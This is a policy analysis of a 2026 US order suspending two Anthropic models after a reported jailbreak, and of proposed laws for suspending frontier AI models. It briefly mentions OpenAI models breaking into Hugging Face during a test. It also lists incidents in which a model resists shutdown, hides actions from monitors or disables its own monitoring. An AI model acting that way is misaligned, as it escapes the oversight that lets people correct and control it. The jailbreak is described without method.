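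Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding.

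Accounts of the next step differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, but Amodei had declined. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Amazon's finding changed officials' minds.

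Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

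The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. But a "foreign person" included anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. Many people also reached the models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business clients that their sales platforms and coding tools might be sending requests to the models automatically.

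Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order. With so little time and the threat of prosecution, cutting off everyone was the only safe way to obey. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

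### The "is informed" letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

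Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. The Department can send it confidentially to a single company, and it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The procedure came with few checks, as the table shows.

| Check | What the procedure required | What happened |
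|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | None | Lutnick cited the military intelligence risk but gave no evidence; Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
| Notice to Congress | None before the order took effect | House members wrote to ask for the reasons |
| Hearing | None | Anthropic negotiated with officials while its models were offline |
| Court review | None unless somebody sued | A customer sued on 23 June and later dropped the case |
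| End date | None | Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June |

The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the general statute that lets judges set aside arbitrary agency action, so anyone who sues has to argue that the Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Other departments did not review the order either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve the letter that required Anthropic to apply for a licence.

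### How access came back

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, because security teams use such models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the talks continued for two weeks.

During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

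On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. They included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the remaining controls.

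OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day as the partial release of Mythos 5. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to start with a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for 9 July.

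| Model | Limits began | Limits eased or ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, selected US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Mythos 5, licence requirement for everyone else | 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Fable 5, licence requirement | 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Fable 5, time offline | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, preview for selected partners | 26 June | 9 July (planned) | 13 |

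### Whether the danger justified the order

The government had reason to worry about these models. Anthropic itself had warned in April that an earlier Mythos model was too good at finding vulnerabilities to distribute widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 had the same skill, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that skill. On launch day, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that its team had developed a jailbreak within hours and had since made "substantial progress" towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

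Waiting to suspend the models also carried a risk, since Anthropic could restore them later but nobody could undo a successful attack. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. Sacks presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had found nothing that needed a model this powerful. When Anthropic repeated their work, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked "questions normal defenders would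 ask AI".

Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such work for the Department. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. They may have reached that view only after the order, and the Center's opinion of the safeguards in general does not show how serious one jailbreak was.

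Judging by the public evidence, the response seems out of proportion to the danger. But most of that evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran after 12 June, and officials could not have waited two weeks for it if the threat had been real. A halt of a few days while specialists checked the Amazon report is therefore easier to defend than an 18-day halt. The procedure did not require Lutnick to reconsider once the results came in.

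### Whether the law allowed it

Export control law traditionally applies when a company hands something over, such as a chip or a file. Users of Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the Department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Department already had that power.

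The choice of regulation was also odd, because Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence users in particular countries, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the Department might answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually gives away some of the technology. But the regulations do not restrict giving foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. By comparison, distillation seems a weak reason to treat every conversation with a model as an export.

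Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the authority at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from users, which was in dispute.

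### Whether the government was punishing Anthropic

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Zvi writes in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that even Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, could not tell whether the government's motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security.

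In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The decision makes the suspicion about June more reasonable, but it concerned a different department and dispute.

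The Commerce Department negotiated from the first weekend and lifted the controls within three weeks, which is the best evidence against a vendetta. It also sought limits on GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider worry about models' hacking skills. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had launched. If Sacks is right that Amodei had already refused a request, that would explain the difference. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no published record of who asked for what, and when.

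### What Congress and the courts could do

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the evidence was, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to regain access and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear secret material in a closed session. Legislators would need answers to much the same questions before a confirmation vote, but these members had no vote to withhold if Lutnick ignored them.

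Unlike Canadian ministers in 2022, Lutnick had no duty to give the legislature written reasons. Kessler defended the order at a House hearing in July, after the models were back online. Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act that month.

No court ruled on the order. The customer who sued, Legion LegalTech, dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Canadian judges ruled on the 2022 declaration even though it had ended, but future Commerce secretaries have no equivalent ruling on "is informed" letters for AI models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new releases.

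A 30-day expiry, like the one for a Canadian public order emergency, would not have shortened the order, which ended sooner because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was losing business, and, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban could have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry. A smaller company with fewer customers might have waited much longer for officials to respond.

Early review could have made more difference to the order's terms. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted them on 26 June. Rozenshtein had warned on the first Monday that such a rule could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Anyone with the authority to amend the order could have added the exemption in the first days.

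Lutnick also decided alone what would be enough to lift the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers and a share of computing power for its research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing, and it may well improve safety. But Anthropic made these promises while its best models were under an order with no end date, and Congress had no part in deciding whether the government should ask for such promises.

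The limits on GPT-5.6 would be harder to put to a legislative vote because OpenAI complied with a request, which left no order for Congress to reject or a judge to review. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their cybersecurity models, although the White House described participation as voluntary. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product on a Friday evening has good reason to agree to such requests.

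## Laws and bills that would let a government suspend a frontier model

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, about six weeks after the June order. The bill's five original cosponsors included a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model in an emergency. The section includes an expiry date, a renewal rule and a duty to inform Congress, but no confirmation vote.

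### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

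The harm must also result from the model doing one of four things: giving someone help that is not publicly available to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Putting a million people out of work would not meet the definition, however large the financial loss.

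The bill then defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and it applies the word to the risk rather than the disaster. A model that already poses a foreseeable risk of a disaster next year therefore arguably qualifies today, even though people would not ordinarily call that disaster imminent. A court might read the phrase more strictly, but a Secretary would have a reasonable argument for acting early.

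The definition is less clear about a dangerous skill that several models share. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, but not if the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers, Anthropic's main defence in June, would therefore not qualify a company for this exclusion. The company could still argue that such help is "publicly available" and so falls outside the part of the definition about weapons. Because competing models often have similar abilities, Congress would need to settle this point before the first dispute.

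### Who and what an order can cover

Section 8 applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The bill's strictest audit rules apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but a much smaller company could still receive an emergency order. If the outside auditors of the largest companies concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary.

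The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, certain uses or one way of accessing the model, or make it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. An official worried about a jailbreak could suspend public access until the company fixed it, but let security teams keep using the model.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could make a small change and release the model under a new name. The rule binds the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to get around the order. Suspending a model that a competitor had independently trained on the same outputs would require a separate order.

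### Provisional and final orders

Every suspension would begin with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close to allow that, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and must state what would have to change for the Secretary to lift it.

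A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can choose the official who runs the hearing, so the hearing is hardly independent. But the government has to prove its case and let the company see all the information behind the order. The provisional order ends within seven days of the decision, or sooner if the 45 days run out first.

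To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a *final order* before the provisional one lapses. The final order requires a full written finding, and any hearing the company requested must be over. If the provisional order lapses first, the suspension ends, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts. The bill does not require another hearing before a renewal. The company can ask at any time for the order to be lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift an order once the company has met its conditions or the imminent risk has ended.

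Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March. If it waits until 11 March to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and the order expires on 15 April. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July. One official could therefore suspend the model for 135 days before having to renew the order.

Companies would face civil penalties of up to $10 million for each day of a violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

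### What courts and Congress could do

A company could not ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. An order as short as the one in June would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence. The delay gives officials time to assemble their case and prevents a judge from restoring access to a dangerous model after only a few hours' argument. But the weakest orders, which the government would drop before the 45 days were up, might never reach a court.

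The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. This might not help a company that believes an order punishes it for criticising the government, because the company would be challenging that one order, not the Act. American courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims completely, so a judge might hear the case anyway. A broader exception would be safer.

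The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Congress would hear about an order much sooner than the courts would. The Secretary would have three days to send each order or renewal to four committees, two in each chamber, along with the reasons and any technical assessment. Secret material could go in a classified annex. The Secretary would also notify the committees within seven days after an order ended and send them a general report twice a year. Members could therefore know more about the evidence than Canadian MPs did when they voted in February 2022.

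Congressional committees could hold hearings or object publicly, but they would not vote on the order, and it would remain in force whatever their view. To end an order against the Secretary's wishes, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. The public would have even less influence at first, because the Secretary must publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but need not publish provisional ones.

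### The only route, even for the president

The bill would make section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the company could sue to stop it. This addresses a problem seen in Britain, South Africa and the United States, where governments avoided strict emergency procedures by using other laws.

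However, the clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The export-control letter in June cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the technology. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that section 8 did not apply. The company would then have to show that the real concern was a catastrophic risk, which would be difficult if the government kept its evidence secret. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the procedure to any order that takes a frontier model away from its users, whatever the stated reason.

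### The case for the FRONTIER Act and its progress

The bill's sponsors argue it focuses on the few companies building the most advanced models and gives them one set of national rules. The bill would override state laws on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Companies welcome this because they would not have to follow different rules in each state. Critics fear that Congress would replace working state laws with weaker federal ones, and consumer and safety groups have urged senators to let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

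Some members of Congress wanted to strengthen the bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules on containing models and to get a committee vote in September. House committees had approved 11 other AI bills or related measures over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none had reached the full House.

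By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law letting the federal government suspend frontier models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then must start again. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Trahan or another supporter could reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, but a Republican president could still veto it.

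### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them act on a risk.

Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other incidents are covered even if they cause no damage, such as when a model resists a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

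The Secretary would therefore sometimes have to wait longer than under the FRONTIER Act and could sometimes act sooner. If researchers found a way to make a model design a biological weapon, but nobody had used it yet, there would probably be no covered incident. But the Secretary could order a shutdown if a model quietly switched off its own monitoring while doing harmless office work, because that would be a covered incident.

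The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. This makes sense when researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, but it could lead to arguments over a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and its records, which would help investigators and allow the service to be restored later. It must also tell users about the order where practicable, and the government must check that the company has complied. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty.

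The safeguards for the company are much weaker. An order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it when the danger ends. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the model stays offline. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a second order. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

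The best argument for the bill is that it would make companies build and maintain the means of stopping a model before anyone needs them. A legal order is of little use if engineers have to work out during an attack how to comply. This requirement could be combined with the FRONTIER Act's more careful procedure, since a shutdown mechanism does not require orders to last indefinitely.

### The Senate negotiations

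In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how far the power should go.

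The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would make emergency orders less dependent on officials discovering a flaw. A company that could not show how it had tested a model would be in trouble even if nobody had found a flaw in it.

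Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the main disagreement was over who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Government testing would give a Secretary evidence from outside the company and its competitors, but the laboratories would need enough staff to keep up with new releases.

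The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the proposed power to block releases would also cover models already in use.

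### Anthropic's proposal to ask a judge first

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, Commerce officials would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The judge could order a suspension if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The threshold would again be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

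Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can stop a model immediately, and a judge can review the evidence only after a final order. Under Anthropic's proposal, the model stays available until a judge agrees with the government. This would be valuable protection against an official with a grudge, but dangerous if attackers were already using the model and the judge needed several days to understand the evidence.

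Requiring a judge's approval need not cause a long delay. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Congress could let a judge suspend a model for a few days on preliminary evidence and require a fuller hearing before any extension. A judge would have no more technical training than most legislators, but could question experts on both sides and would not depend on a party leader.

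The draft's weakness is that Anthropic, which wrote it, would benefit from a high threshold and from rules that made it harder to suspend its models. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act, while the company called its policies sensible. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The News International noted that Democrats have resisted such proposals.

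### California, Britain and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, but it does not let an official suspend a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Recommendations from November 2026 address the subject again, but no official could use them without legislation.

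A state power to suspend models might survive the FRONTIER Act. The bill's clause on exclusive authority binds only federal officials, and its list of the state laws it would override does not mention emergency suspensions. Companies would probably argue in court that Congress intended a single national procedure. That argument would have some practical force, because a company ordered to suspend a model in California might find it easiest to suspend it everywhere.

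The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to protect essential services and the companies that support them, including large data centres. The original bill would let ministers give these companies binding directions for national security reasons. A proposed amendment would add emergency powers over AI. An order to a data centre could stop a model even if its developer refused to cooperate. But it would work only for computers in Britain, and American companies run much of their computing elsewhere.

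Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), already in force, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask a company to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

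Before restricting a model, the Commission can evaluate it, discuss the results with the company and make the company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. This process suits a problem that develops over months better than an attack that is already under way, and the Act has no separate emergency procedure for these models with its own deadlines. A restriction has no automatic expiry date, and neither the European Parliament nor the national governments vote to confirm it. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

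The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a dangerous training run inside a company. A recall also would not reach copies of open weights.

| Law or proposal | Who can suspend a model | Trigger | How long | Who reviews it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | The Secretary at a hearing; a court after a final order | Not law |
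| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No expiry date | The Secretary on request; a federal appeals court | Not law |
| Senate draft | The government; details undecided | Model considered unsafe | Undecided | Federal court | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | No period reported | The judge, before the suspension | Not law |
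| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate to enforce the rules or address a systemic risk | No expiry date | EU courts | In force |

None of these gives a legislature a vote on an individual suspension.

### What Canada could do

In June 2022, four months after the convoy emergency, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that was never enacted. The Act would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or offering it to others, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have filed the order in the Federal Court to make it enforceable like a court order.

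The bill's definition of harm included injury to a single person, damage to their property or economic loss, a far lower threshold than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act. A low threshold made some sense because the bill was meant for systems such as those that screen job applicants, as well as more powerful ones. But the bill left the government to define "high-impact" later in regulations, so members of Parliament were asked to approve a power without knowing which systems it covered. Critics also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also regulate it.

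The bill, which would have created a power to stop a high-impact system, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the minister for AI that May, indicated that he did not intend to bring it back in the same form.

The cabinet might consider the *Emergencies Act* instead, but the Act's categories of emergency fit AI awkwardly. If a malfunctioning model shut down hospitals or power stations, the cabinet could call that an accident and declare a public welfare emergency. A deliberate cyberattack would be harder to call an accident. In either case, the declaration would not give the cabinet a general power to shut down an online service.

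An AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid might qualify as a public order emergency. The discovery of a jailbreak probably would not, especially since the Federal Court of Appeal required objective evidence of a threat in the convoy case. During a public order emergency, the cabinet can regulate or prohibit the use of specified property, which might include a data centre in Canada or a copy of a model stored there.

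The closest fit is an international emergency, in which the cabinet can regulate a specified industry or service, including its equipment, a power broad enough to cover an AI company. If a hostile government were using a model to attack Canadian hospitals, the cabinet could plausibly order companies in Canada to stop running it. It could do very little about a model running in the United States beyond restricting access from Canada.

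If Parliament passed a statute with a power like the one in Bill C-27, the cabinet would find it harder to justify using the *Emergencies Act* against an AI model, because it would have to show that the new law was not enough. The cabinet would also have less need to go before Parliament, because Bill C-27 did not require Parliament to confirm the minister's orders and set no expiry date for them.

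## A suspension order with a confirmation vote and an expiry date

None of the American bills gives legislators a vote on an order to suspend a model. This section's hypothetical design, called the combined version, adds one. No bill before Congress contains all of it, but most of its parts come from Canada's *Emergencies Act*, the FRONTIER Act and the ARTICLE ONE Act. The ARTICLE ONE Act, in the June 2026 text from Rep. Roy's office, is the closest American proposal, although it covers presidential emergencies in general and does not mention AI.

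### Issuing the order

The combined version uses the FRONTIER Act's legal test for acting, an imminent catastrophic risk, because the AI Kill Switch Act's test would not cover a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. It also adapts the Canadian rule that an emergency must be beyond the reach of ordinary law. The Secretary of Commerce would have to explain why a smaller step, such as closing certain accounts or blocking one kind of request, would not be enough, and state whether other available models can already do the same thing.

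A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act needs no technical assessment, which is reasonable at first but hard to defend a week later. The combined version therefore requires a page of reasons with the order and a full written finding within three days. The finding would set out the facts, the tests, who ran them, and what officials and the company had said to each other beforehand.

That last item comes from the dispute over June's order. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), an opinion piece, found it suspicious that officials discovered a threat soon after failing to punish Anthropic in another dispute. A written finding makes it harder for officials to change their stated reasons later, though it cannot prove that their motives were good. In Canada, for example, judges held ministers to the reasons they had given Parliament.

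The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The combined version keeps the FRONTIER Act's rule that the company gets a warning first if there is time. It lets the company challenge the order in court the day it arrives, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to approve the order beforehand. The combined version exempts engineers repairing the flaw, whatever their nationality, because June's order shut some of Anthropic's own staff out for two weeks.

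### Getting to a vote

Canadian ministers have seven sitting days to table their motion. In the combined version, the Secretary has three calendar days to send both chambers the finding and a draft resolution of approval. The FRONTIER Act already sets a three-day deadline for reporting an order to four committees, so this adds little work. The deadline is in calendar days because a count of sitting days would stop during a recess while the model stayed offline.

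The ARTICLE ONE Act contains a procedure that could be used for the vote. A committee has ten days to consider the resolution, after which it moves on automatically. The House then debates it for two hours. The Senate can spend four hours debating whether to take it up and ten more on the resolution itself, so a minority cannot block it by talking. The combined version cuts the committee's time to seven days and requires both chambers to vote by the 24th day. Members cannot attach unrelated amendments, but they can strike out individual powers. They could likewise strike out part of a suspension order, for example to let hospitals and security teams use the model again while it stays closed to the public.

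The Congressional Research Service explains that deadlines like these count as each chamber's own rules, so the chamber can change them without passing a law. House leaders did this to put off the tariff votes. In the combined version, delaying a vote to protect the Secretary would backfire, because an order without a vote would end.

Under the lapse rule, the suspension ends after 30 days unless Congress has enacted the resolution approving it. Both chambers must approve, so either one can end the order by declining to pass the resolution. Canada also lets either House end an emergency, by voting it down.

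A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders takes the opposite approach to data centres. Under the Senate text, companies could not build or upgrade large AI data centres until Congress enacted certain laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release. If Congress did nothing, the ban would never expire. Supporters of a pause may want that pressure on Congress, but an order that one official issues against one company should not become permanent because legislators didn't find time to vote on it.

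The drawback is that a dangerous model could return for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service warns that other business can delay a vote even on a measure Congress supports. AI legislation has already stalled, and in September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A guaranteed vote on a fixed day reduces the risk. The combined version also borrows an exception from the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which the 30 days start when Congress next convenes if an attack physically prevents it from meeting.

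Congress could also let a judge extend an order once, for perhaps two weeks. The judge would have to be free to extend the order or refuse, whatever either chamber had done. If the law allowed an extension only when neither chamber had voted against the order, one chamber's vote would have legal force on its own, which the Supreme Court has forbidden since *INS v. Chadha*.

### How long the order lasts

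The first order would last 30 days, the same as a Canadian public order emergency and two weeks less than the FRONTIER Act's provisional order. That leaves time for a serious attempt at repair. In June, Anthropic built a new safeguard and satisfied officials within 18 days. An approved order would run for another 60 days, compared with 90 under the FRONTIER Act. Shorter periods would provide fresher evidence for each vote but require more votes, and 60-day renewals already require about six a year on each suspended model.

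In the two weeks before requesting a renewal, the Secretary would have to test the current version of the model with its current safeguards. Congress would then have to enact another resolution, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could grant the renewal alone.

A government that loses a vote might issue the order again. The ARTICLE ONE Act prevents this by barring the president from declaring another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the presidential term. The combined version uses the FRONTIER Act's more flexible test, which requires any new order to be based on materially different facts. A newly discovered jailbreak would meet this test, but reissuing the order over the original jailbreak would not.

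Early revocation is harder in the United States than in Canada. Once Congress has approved an order by law, it can end the order early only by passing another law, which the president could veto. An early end would therefore depend on the Secretary and the courts. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the company had met its conditions, and would have five days to answer a request, instead of the FRONTIER Act's 14. If the Secretary refused, the company could go straight to a judge.

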